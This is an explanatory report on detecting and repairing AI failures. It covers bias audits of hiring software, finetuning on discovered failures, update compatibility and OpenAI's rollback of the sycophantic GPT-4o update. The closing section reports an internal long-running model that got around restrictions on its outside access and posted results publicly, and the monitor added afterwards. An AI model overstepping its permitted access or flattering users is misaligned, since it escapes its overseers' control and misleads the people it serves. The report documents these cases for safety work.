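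### When the data leave people out

If a group is missing from the held-out data, its measured share is zero, so μΔ is also zero. The program therefore rejects every submission for that group, however badly the model performs on it. If the hospital's held-out recordings come only from permanent staff, no finder can win a bounty for a failure on temporary nurses until the hospital records some of them.

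The data can also lack the information needed to do better. Suppose a model predicts which patients will miss an appointment and does badly for people in one district, because the bus service there is unreliable and no one has recorded bus delays. Any proposed model h has to work from the same inputs, so it fails too. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that if a group's error rate stays high after many people have tried to improve it, the developer should collect better data on that group. That is sensible, but the error rate could also stay high because the task is inherently harder for that group, or because the finders weren't very good.

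A bad repair can pass a check on held-out data if those data share the training data's bias. The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets*, describes skin photos from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic's photos often included a ruler, which doctors use to track tumour growth, so a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer. Held-out photos from the same clinics would have the same pattern, so a finder's model that relied on rulers could pass the check and then fail on a patient's own phone photo.

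Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for such shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. In a set of medical images, the features it rated most likely to cause bias were image height, image width and year of collection, all of which a team would have missed if it had checked only age, sex and race.

### What an average across employers hides

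Even when the data includes the right people, pooling the results can make it hard to tell where the problem is. Bommasani and colleagues studied records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database, and it recommends applicants who score 0.5 or more. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022.

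US regulators use a "four-fifths rule" to decide when a hiring process deserves scrutiny. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of applications from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

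The researchers then separately tested each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. They found it against Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. Because they tested many positions, they applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, they would have found adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of positions.

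In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained how pooling results across jobs can hide adverse impact. She described software that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. In an invented example, each job attracts 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants. The software recommends 70% of the Black applicants and 50% of the White ones for the warehouse job, and 40% and 60% for the finance job. Both groups have an overall rate of 55%, but the Black applicants' rate for the finance job is only 0.67 times the White applicants' rate. The real gaps were less balanced, since only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against White applicants. Many positions with small gaps probably diluted the large gaps in the others.

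Sorting positions by type of occupation didn't help much either, since the pooled ratios fell below 0.8 only for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering. Yet New York City's guidance on auditing hiring software includes an example that appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

In an earlier study funded by pymetrics, researchers inspected seven of the company's models and found that it constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The people who later applied may have differed from those in the training data, which would explain how a model could pass its test and still produce a gap once in use.

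These differences in who gets recommended don't by themselves establish any of the three claims about bias. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they couldn't count errors. The models scored people's play, so the researchers had no name to swap. They also couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer acted illegally.

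A bounty based on pymetrics' own labels would not show whether the gap is avoidable, because those labels record who already works for the client. If a company had hired few Black people in the past, a model that predicted its workforce more accurately might recommend even fewer. To find out, an employer would need to know how people perform after hiring, including some whom the software had rejected.

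The study also found a harm that no comparison between groups would reveal. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the average rate, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would explain. Applicants' game results stay on file for 330 days, and models that weigh them similarly will keep rejecting the same people. These applicants need not share a race, sex or age, and each employer sees only one rejection. The researchers could see the pattern because they could follow the same person across employers.

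## Training on the failures found, and testing again

Professional transcribers could make out most of the words that the hospital's recogniser got wrong at noisy bedsides, so better training might remove many of those errors. Suppose the hospital has collected 300 failed transcripts from nurses with the affected accent and decides to finetune on them. It first needs to correct the transcripts, so that the recogniser trains on the right words. It also needs other recordings to keep the recogniser from learning the wrong patterns.

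### Turning failed tests into training data

Someone first has to supply the right answers. For a classifier this takes almost no extra work, because a person who marks a photo of a banana as a failure already knows the right label. Gao and colleagues point out that other systems take more work. If a detector misses a bicycle, someone has to mark where the bicycle is, and if a caption is wrong, someone has to write a better one. The hospital would have to pay people to type out all 300 recordings.

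When an agent fails at a long task, most of its steps may have been fine. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how annotators replay tasks failed by an agent that works from screenshots, including some tasks from real use. They find the first key error and record the action the agent should have taken. The training example keeps the earlier steps as history, so the agent learns what to do in the situation where it went wrong. *RESCUE* (2026) describes a similar repair for written reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro keeps the valid steps and changes only what it must to reach the right answer.

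The team then adds cases that resemble the failures but that the system should keep answering as it does now. If "fifteen" is the right answer in every noisy training recording, the recogniser might learn to write "fifteen" whenever an alarm is sounding. The hospital should therefore include noisy recordings in which the nurse said "fifty". Such examples are called hard negatives. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic repair system that creates one for each difficult case.

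The retraining set also includes ordinary data, because a model trained on a narrow set can lose earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Ribeiro and Lundberg used equal amounts of repair data and original training data. Atreja and colleagues aim for 40–60% corrected failures, 25–35% hard negatives and 10–20% earlier training data. *Programming with Data* (2026) describes a similar mixture, in which each subject's share of the new examples matches its share of the errors.

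Before any training, the hospital has to set aside some recordings from the failure group, because a test can't measure success once the model has trained on it. If the recogniser trains on all 300 recordings and then transcribes them correctly, it may have learned to recognise the accent in noise, or it may have memorised the recordings. Ribeiro and Lundberg accept that training on a test "invalidates" it, because AdaTest makes new ones quickly. A team with an expensive handmade test suite would lose more by training on it.

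A random split may not be enough either. If the 300 recordings come from six nurses, a random tenth of them will contain the same six voices, so the hospital should hold out every recording from one or two nurses. If a helper model writes ten variations on each failed case, all ten have to go on the same side of the split.

### AdaTest's debugging loop

Even a careful repair can introduce a new error, so Ribeiro and Lundberg search for errors again after each one. In their example, they finetuned a sentiment model, RoBERTa-Large, on the neutral statements about immigration that a different, commercial classifier had rated as negative, such as "I am an undocumented new hire". RoBERTa-Large then rated these statements correctly, but it also often rated clearly positive or negative statements about immigration as neutral. These included "I am against all deportations" and "I oppose the Muslim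 ban", which the testers counted as negative because they express opposition. The model had apparently learned that any sentence about immigration is neutral.

Another round of AdaTest on the repaired model found these sentences. After finetuning on both kinds, the model got both right. The second round supplied the hard negatives that the first repair had lacked, so nobody had to foresee the shortcut.

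The team building a model to detect tasks in emails had the same experience. They trained it on tasks it had missed, such as "the experiment will be run next week", and it began to label "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task. They found and fixed this in the next round.

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared the loop with data from CheckList's sentence templates. They used a sentiment model and a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and counted a CheckList topic as failed if the error rate was above 20%. The question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model 11 of 39. For six of each model's failed topics, they either took 50 examples from the templates or started with five examples and repeated the loop until new failures became hard to find. The loop took three or four rounds on average and produced about 42 tests per topic for the question model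 and 56 for the sentiment model.

In the vast majority of cases, training on the loop's data fixed the chosen topics and several others without breaking any. Training on the template data often broke topics that the model had passed. Training on data from only the first round of the loop also tended to break other topics, so much of the benefit seems to come from searching again after the repair. The table shows accuracy after training on all six topics.

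| Test data | Before repair | Templates | AdaTest loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs, ordinary | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Question pairs, difficult outside set | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, difficult outside set | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

After the loop, the question model scored 0.8 points lower on ordinary pairs, a small but statistically significant loss, and 9.4 points higher on difficult ones. More data did not make up for poor targeting. Training on thousands of labelled question pairs from Polyjuice, a method that edits existing sentences to make new examples, fixed two topics and broke one, while training on 250 pairs from AdaTest fixed 11 and broke none.

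The task detector gives the most realistic comparison, because the researchers tested it on text from two sources the team hadn't used for training. Its F1 was 51.4 and 54.4 out of 100 before repair, and 65.6 and 66.0 with data the team had earlier generated using GPT-3. After one team member spent about three hours on the debugging loop, F1 was 77.3 and 76.5.

### Repairing an image classifier

Gao and colleagues finetuned ViT-H/14 on 600 photos, 20 from each of the 30 AdaVision failure groups that they had compared with Domino's groups. As in the Deblinder experiment, they also trained another version of the model on ordinary photos of the same six kinds of object.

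| Test photos | Before | 600 ordinary photos | 600 photos from AdaVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photos from the 30 groups | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same groups, photos from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 19 control groups | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| Five shifted test sets, the six objects | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Five shifted test sets, all objects | 77.7% | 78.0% | 78.2% |

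The repair raised accuracy on the discovered groups by 18.6 points without any loss on ImageNet, but training on ordinary photos of the same objects raised it by 9.9 points. On the shifted test sets, which contain unusual pictures such as sketches, the repair gained 6 points and the ordinary photos gained 4.1. Searching for failures still helped, but a report with only the "before" and "after" figures would make it look about twice as effective on the discovered groups as it was.

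The control groups covered things the repair might have damaged. For example, the model had mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, so the researchers checked that it could still recognise real consommé. They ran only one round of repair, on a very large model. They warn that smaller models may forget more and may need ordinary data mixed into the training data.

### Choosing which cases to label

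A deployed system can produce far more doubtful outputs than people can label. One solution is to write rules that catch outputs that are almost certainly wrong. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, call such a rule a model assertion. It is a short program that reads the model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means no alarm.

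People can use rules to spot possible mistakes in a model's output without knowing the right answer. For example, a car in a video shouldn't vanish for one frame and then return, and three vehicles shouldn't overlap almost completely. The camera and laser scanner on a self-driving car should agree about what is there. A program that classifies heart rhythms shouldn't switch to another diagnosis and back within 30 seconds, since European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to detect atrial fibrillation.

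Each rule took at most 60 lines of code. The researchers checked 50 random alarms per rule and found that 88% to 100% were real model errors. Some were unknown unknowns, errors among the model's most confident detections. This check didn't measure how many errors the rules missed. For example, a model that labels a truck as a car in every frame sets off no alarm, because its output is consistent.

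Kang and colleagues use a bandit algorithm called BAL to choose which flagged cases to label. In the first round, it samples at random from each rule's flagged cases. People label them, the model trains on the labels, and the algorithm measures how much less often each rule now flags a case. In the next round, it gives more labels to rules whose flags dropped more, because labelling those cases seems to help. Within each rule, it favours cases with higher severity scores. It always spreads a quarter of the labels evenly over the rules so that none is neglected. If no rule's flags drop by at least 1%, it switches to choosing cases at random or by the model's uncertainty.

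Suppose the hospital has one rule for impossible doses and another for drug names unknown to its pharmacy, and can label 100 examples per round. After the first round, dose alarms fall by 20% and drug-name alarms by 5%. In the next round, the hospital spreads 25 labels evenly and divides the other 75 in proportion to those drops, with 60 for doses and 15 for drug names.

On street video, BAL reached a given accuracy with 40% fewer labels than either random choice or choosing the least certain cases. On heart recordings, for which the researchers had only one rule, choosing flagged cases did about as well as choosing uncertain ones. BAL uses a drop in flagged cases as a sign that the model has improved, but a detector that stopped reporting cars would never set off the rule about vanishing cars. The team therefore still needs held-out labels to check whether the model is better.

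Some rules can also supply a provisional correction. If a detector misses a car in one video frame, a program can fill in the car's position from the frames before and after. Training on 1,000 frames with such corrections raised the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. For heart recordings, accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 72.1%.

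Human labels also need checking, because if a labeller misses the same parked car as the model, finetuning on that label will reinforce the error. Kang's *Monitoring and Quality Assurance in Complex ML Deployments with Assertions* describes a later tool that learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal, then looks for objects that labellers probably missed. With its help, an expert auditor confirmed errors in 70% of the validation scenes in a public self-driving dataset from Lyft.

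### Repairs that move the failure

A repair can also make a different failure the most prominent one. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) map a model's failures over a range of conditions to see how the map changes after finetuning. A person first lists the conditions to vary. For the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, these were three descriptive words, three professions and three places, giving 27 combinations.

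A reinforcement learning program then tries different combinations and gets a higher reward when the output is worse. It explores widely at first and later spends more time where failures are common. In one version of the image experiment, people supplied the rewards by scoring images for bias and quality 1,000 times. The search produces an estimate of how likely each combination is to cause a failure.

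A person looks at this map and selects the failures worth fixing. If a car's vision system fails equally often in snow and rain, a person who knows the car will drive in a tropical city can ignore the snow failures. This feedback consists of only one to four choices, but people also have to provide the 1,000 scores.

Stable Diffusion had produced more men than women for the prompts in question, so Sagar and colleagues finetuned it on pictures of men and women from another image generator, DALL-E 3. The ratio of men to women fell from 1.65 to 1.16, or from about 62% men to 54%. The number of images in which people couldn't tell the person's gender also fell, by 43%, so part of the change in the ratio may come from images that would have been too ambiguous to count before.

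After finetuning, the most likely failure changed from artists in research centres to scientists in corporate offices. Similarly, a text summariser's main failure changed from texts with a deleted word to texts with a repeated word. The researchers suggest finetuning again on the new failure if it matters. But the map covers only the conditions someone listed, so a failure that moves outside them will seem to have disappeared.

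### When training on failures makes a model worse

Training a model on examples that people wrote to make it fail could make it worse at ordinary cases, because those examples are unusual. An early study, *Adversarial NLI* (2019), reported that models became more robust over three rounds in which people wrote examples to fool them. A later randomised experiment by Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), had less favourable results.

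Researchers asked crowd workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned each worker to try to fool one of two models, BERT or ELECTRA, or simply to write questions. They then trained some models on the adversarial questions and others on the same number of ordinary ones. Training on questions that had fooled BERT generally improved results on older adversarial tests. But BERT itself did significantly worse on nine of 12 other datasets than when it trained on ordinary questions. On one set of biomedical questions, it gave exactly the right answer 23.5% of the time, compared with 35.1% after training on ordinary questions.

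The workers had probably stopped asking questions that BERT could already answer. In samples of 1,130 questions, the ordinary set had 220 beginning with "who" and 148 with "when", while the set BERT got wrong had 159 with "who" and 50 with "when". A model trained on the questions BERT got wrong therefore gets less practice with simple questions about people and dates.

Training on a random sample of all the questions the adversarial workers wrote usually produced better models than training only on the questions the target model got wrong. Adding the original training data also narrowed the gap on several datasets, though not all. A team that searches for failures should therefore save the tests that the model passes and use some of them in training.

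*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether more rounds of finding failures and retraining would help. Workers read one of ten passages and wrote statements that either followed from it or didn't. In one version of the experiment, the researchers updated the model after each of 20 rounds, so workers had to keep finding new ways to fool it. For the first four rounds, a model trained on ordinary examples did better than one trained on these adversarial examples. After 20 rounds, the adversarially trained model made 26% fewer errors than the other on a test that experts had written without trying to fool any model. Its accuracy was 84.4%, well below the human figure of 93.2%, and each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

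The expert test used the same ten passages as the training data. On outside datasets, none of the data collected over 20 rounds noticeably improved the model. Wallace and colleagues showed that repeated collection can make a model more reliable on material that people have searched thoroughly, but they did not overturn Kaushik and colleagues' finding about other material.

### Repairing language models from failures in use

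Since 2025, researchers have automated much of this work for language models. Atreja and colleagues at Fastino Labs built a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads cases where a small deployed model was judged to have failed, sorts them and writes extra tests to confirm each weakness. It then builds training data, retrains the model and checks the result, repeating the cycle if necessary. The system improved or maintained performance in all seven of the company's test scenarios, while what the researchers call naive retraining lost up to 43 points. The scenarios used synthetic logs with increasing amounts of noise, so the results show that careless retraining can do great damage, but not how often it does so in real companies.

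The system accepts an update only if the new model gets at most two previously correct cases wrong in a held-out regression set. How much this protects users depends on the size of the set. With 100 cases, an update that breaks 2% of what the old model got right would still pass about two times in three. A group that makes up 2% of those 100 cases has only two, so the new model could get the whole group wrong and still pass.

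Training on more of the discovered failures doesn't always fix a model better. *ProbeLLM* reports that finetuning two models on discovered failures helped them with similar errors, and that the gains increased until about 150–200 examples, then shrank. The researchers suspect that training on too many near-identical failures makes a model learn narrow patterns. Performance on general tests stayed stable throughout.

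Other repairs have fixed only a small share of failures. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) examines models that fail when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Finetuning a few layers of Llama-3 fixed 11.3% of these failures. Adding a correction to the models' internal activations fixed 5.2% to 12.2%, depending on the model. Editing the weights of a Qwen model made it slightly worse. Each of these methods changes only a small part of a model or leaves its weights alone, so these results don't show that full finetuning would do as badly.

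*Repairs for Whom?* (2026) recommends testing fixes for a failed agent on the agent in use, because a fix that works with a stronger model may not work with the deployed one.

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few accounts from real use. It describes NVIDIA's internal assistant, which serves more than 30,000 employees. Shukla and colleagues collected 495 answers that staff had marked with a thumbs-down over three months. In 26 cases (5.25%), the assistant had sent the question to the wrong specialist component. For instance, a question about how many vacation days staff in Canada get went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. In about 3.2%, the assistant had reworded the question wrongly. In one example, it expanded "RESS", the real estate and site services team, to "Resource".

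The team finetuned replacements for both parts. The new router kept accuracy at 96% with about a tenth as many parameters as the old one, and responded 70% faster. Accuracy in rewording rose by 3.7%, but the team measured this on synthetic examples. They had expanded the failed questions into 5,000 examples before dividing them into training and test sets. Unless they kept variations on the same question together, part of the gain could come from test examples that closely resembled training examples. Fixing both parts perfectly would have prevented only about 42 of the 495 complaints.

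## Deciding whether to retrain, make a smaller fix or withdraw

Suppose the company that supplies the hospital's recogniser has finetuned it, and the new version does better on noisy bedside notes from nurses with the affected accent. The company still has to decide whether to install it. Other responses were also possible, and the hospital could have used some of them on the day it confirmed the failure.

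| Response | At the hospital | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Build a new recogniser from a broader set of recordings | The training data has large gaps and there is time to fill them |
| Finetune | Train the present recogniser further on noisy bedside notes | The team can describe the failure group and has labelled examples |
| Change instructions or filters | Hold back any note with an impossible dose | A simple rule catches the error |
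| Send some cases to people | Have a typist transcribe bedside notes | People do better, and staff can tell which cases to send |
| Restrict the use | Allow dictation only in quiet rooms | The failure occurs only in known conditions |
| Roll back | Reinstall last month's version | An update caused the failure |
| Withdraw | Go back to typed notes | The system does more harm than its replacement would |

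The hospital can combine these. It could stop bedside dictation today, pay a typist for three months and then install the finetuned version.

The cause of a failure rules out some responses. The algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs needed a different target, and more training on costs would not have helped. The personal assistant that invented a crisis at Hugging Face mainly needed a change to one line of code. If old bedside microphones cause most of the hospital's errors, replacing them will probably help more than retraining.

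A team should act on less evidence when the errors could do serious harm. Stopping bedside dictation for a week causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so nine bad notes in 60 might justify it if the errors involve drug doses. Retraining takes more effort and can break things that worked, so the team should first confirm the failure on new notes.

Before withdrawing a system, a team has to compare it with whatever would replace it. Suppose the recogniser makes a serious error in 15% of the failure group's notes and 5% of everyone else's, while 8% of typed notes have one because nurses are tired when they type them at the end of a shift. Withdrawing the recogniser completely would help the failure group but harm everyone else, so it would be better to withdraw it only for the failure group.

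### Adding up the errors

Suppose the recogniser transcribes a million notes a month for all the company's customers, and the failure group makes up 2% of them. The new version cuts the group's rate of serious errors from 15% to 6%, a gain of 9 points. Everyone else's rate rises from 5% to 5.1%, a side effect of the finetuning. Each month,

errors removed = 20,000 × 0.09 = 1,800

errors added = 980,000 × 0.001 = 980

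so there are 820 fewer errors in total. If the new version takes three months to build, the group meanwhile suffers 5,400 errors that it would have prevented, which is a good reason to pay for a typist until then.

The answer depends on how much harm each error does. Bedside notes often contain doses, so an error in one may do more harm than an error in a routine letter. The next table shows the monthly balance, counted in ordinary errors avoided, for three possible sizes of side effect.

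| Loss for everyone else | Errors added | Balance if all errors cost the same | Balance if the group's errors cost three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 980 | +820 | +4,420 |
| 0.2 points | 1,960 | −160 | +3,440 |
| 0.5 points | 4,900 | −3,100 | +500 |

With a side effect of 0.2 points, the company would reject the update if it only counted errors, but accept it if each of the group's errors did just 10% more harm than other errors. Weighting errors by harm can also count against the group. If its errors were mostly minor misspellings that did less than about 0.54 times as much harm as other errors (980 / 1,800), even the first update would do more harm than good.

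Comparing only total errors can also favor an update that most people would call unfair. Suppose an update raises the group's error rate from 15% to 24% and lowers everyone else's from 5% to 4.8%. It adds 1,800 errors and removes 1,960, so the total falls by 160. A nurse in the group who dictates 50 notes a month would go from 7.5 bad notes to 12, while a colleague outside it would go from 2.5 to 2.4. The update would worsen service for the nurses who already had the worst service, while the improvement for their colleagues would be too small to notice.

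A company can prevent this by setting limits before it compares totals. For example, it could reject any update that raises a group's error rate by more than one percentage point or leaves any group's rate above 10%, then choose the update with the best total from those that remain. It also needs to check where the 980 new errors fall. Spread over 980,000 notes, they would raise the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points, but if they all fell on 10,000 notes from nurses with a stammer, that group's error rate would rise by almost 10 points.

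The 980 is also a net figure. The new version might make serious errors in 10,000 notes that the old one handled correctly, and get right 9,020 that the old one got wrong. With that many changes in both directions, a test on about 78,000 labelled notes would have only an even chance of detecting the 0.1-point loss. If 15% of the group's notes change, for better or worse, a test on about 70 of them would have the same chance of detecting the group's 9-point gain. A team can therefore easily show that a repair works and still have little idea how much it harms everyone else. Replaying old conversations through a candidate model can supply more cases, but someone or something still has to judge them.

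The company might avoid the trade-off by using the new version for the failure group and the old one for everyone else, as the bias bounty program did with its list of rules. It would then have to maintain two models and recognise the group reliably from each recording.

### When a better model makes its users do worse

The 10,000 newly broken notes also matter because users have learned where they can trust the old version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

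Suppose the doctor had been catching all 50 of the old model's errors per 1,000 patients. The new model makes only 20, but they are in cases the doctor no longer checks, so the doctor and model together go from no errors to as many as 20.

Programmers call an update backward compatible if older software still works with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people. An update is compatible with a particular user if the new model is right on every case where the user trusts the model and the old model was right. Developers rarely know what each user trusts, so the researchers also define a score that leaves users out:

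C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that the old model gets right)

Here h₁ is the old model and h₂ the new one. A score of 1 means that the update introduced no regressions. In the recogniser example, suppose the update also causes errors on 600 of the failure group's notes that the old version got right, and corrects 2,400 others in the group. The new version then gets wrong 10,600 of the 948,000 notes a month that the old one got right. C is still high, at about 0.989.

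Ordinary training gives a developer no reason to avoid such surprises, because it treats a new error like an old one. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

L_c = L + λ · D, where D = 1[h₁(x) = y] · L(x, y, h₂)

L is the usual loss, which is larger when the new model gives the correct label y a lower probability. The bracket equals 1 if the old model was right on input x and 0 if it was wrong. With λ = 1, mistakes on cases the old model got right count double. A larger λ preserves more of the old model's correct answers but usually makes the new model somewhat less accurate.

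The penalty could cancel part of a bias repair. It gives extra weight to the notes the old recogniser got right, which were 95% of most people's notes but only 85% of the failure group's. A team using this method should check for this effect.

To test whether incompatible updates really harm users, the researchers built a game in which paid workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and workers could accept it or press a "compute" button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would expect to earn nothing:

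0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0

Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares. A worker who knew this perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. In the worst case, all its remaining errors would now be on objects the worker had learned to trust, and a worker who kept the old habits would earn

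0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object

In the experiment, workers who got an incompatible update that raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% did worse overall than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its failures again. A compatible update to 85% improved results. This is good evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine how well people and a model do together. But the game had heavy penalties, immediate feedback and simple rules for when Marvin failed. Nurses may never learn that a transcript was wrong, so they might take much longer to adapt to an update, or might never have learned the old pattern of failures.

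Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible ordinary updates are. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved performance, but average compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model got wrong 60% of the cases the old model had got right. A classifier trained on 200 examples is a weak starting point, so these updates changed more than most would. Adding the penalty could raise compatibility considerably with little loss of performance, but performance fell substantially at high compatibility. Training the new model to imitate the old one worked less well, because the new model also copied the old one's badly calibrated confidence.

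A developer can also tell users what has changed. Cabrera, Perer and Hong found that short descriptions of where a model fails can help people correct its mistakes. But if a developer updated the model every few weeks, users would have to keep relearning where it fails.

### New errors in language model updates

Language model updates also break many cases that used to work. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports that new errors were common in text classification even when developers changed the training only slightly.

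In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, to separate real changes from chance variation. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. It did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, improving in law, economics and psychology but getting worse in physics. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, doing better on 15.3% of the questions and worse on 12.7%, although chance could explain the 12.7%.

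Comparing one answer per question from each Llama version would have missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged would not have been reliable. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question are enough for a reasonably stable measurement, so it is practical for a team to repeat its tests.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines five updates to models of similar size. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, the new versions got wrong 25% to 29% of the questions their predecessors had answered correctly. Some of those earlier correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are less likely on school mathematics problems, where the share ranged from 2.6% to 23.6%. The highest share came from an update to Mistral that raised overall accuracy by 12.7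 points.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of cases that looked riskiest back to the old model, but the old model gets some of those cases wrong when the new one would have got them right. In three trials, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. The only gain amounts to about three of 164 programming problems, and Sheng and Lu chose the warning signals after seeing the results. The recogniser's supplier could have the same problem if it ran two versions and chose between them by a risk score.

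Developers can reduce new errors during training instead. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) looked at companies that adapt a general model to one task by training a small add-on. When the general model changes, they have to train the add-on again, and some answers that were right become wrong even if they train it in exactly the same way. The researchers trained a further version of the add-on. Where it predicted the next piece of text correctly, they trained it to predict more like the new model, and where it didn't, more like the old one. In the best result among several updates and tasks, this cut new errors by 40%.

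Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases where both models are wrong in different ways, because users may have learned to cope with a familiar mistake. A nurse who knows that the recogniser confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" will check for it, but that habit helps less if the new version writes "sixteen" instead.

Some evidence suggests that people have to relearn a language model after an update. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By their last sessions with GPT-3.5, they had settled into consistent ways of phrasing requests. After switching, they varied their phrasing about as much as new users do. But these people chose to try a new model, so they may have varied their phrasing out of curiosity rather than difficulty. Like the studies of new errors, this one didn't measure whether users made worse decisions after an update.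 The game with Marvin is more direct evidence of that.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to launch its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. The update had done well in tests, but some expert testers were uneasy about it. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the reactions of trial users and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

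The user data was a poor check for sycophancy. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small trial before launch also relied partly on users' ratings and preferences, so a model that had learned to please people could do well in it. The testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's rules for its behaviour.

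A vague worry can justify a delay if a bad launch would do much more harm than waiting. Suppose a faulty launch would do 20 times as much harm as another week of testing, and the extra week would reveal the fault. Waiting is then worthwhile if the testers have more than a 5% chance of being right. OpenAI hasn't published such a calculation, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a bad launch could affect many people.

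OpenAI tried a quick fix before withdrawing the update. It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. Retraining would have taken longer, and OpenAI could go back to a version that had worked better without knowing the cause, which it was still investigating.

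OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Until then, it had mostly used tests for problems such as hallucination to track progress, and the tests that could stop a launch mainly concerned harm by malicious users. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is testers' judgement and the user data looks good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers. Outsiders can't tell from these promises how often a tester's objection has since stopped a launch.

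### Pausing a long-running model

A year later, OpenAI stopped using a model at a much earlier stage. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, an internal one that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring. It did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered, including getting around restrictions on its access to the outside world. In one case, it was supposed to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it also published them on a public website, following the general instructions for the task.

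OpenAI paused the model and made four changes before letting staff use it again:

1. It turned the failures into new tests. Improvement on these tests went along with safer behaviour in later use.

2. It trained the model further. The model had been forgetting instructions during long tasks, and training it to remember them helped it keep to those instructions for longer.

3. It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and ask the user to look.

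4. It gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

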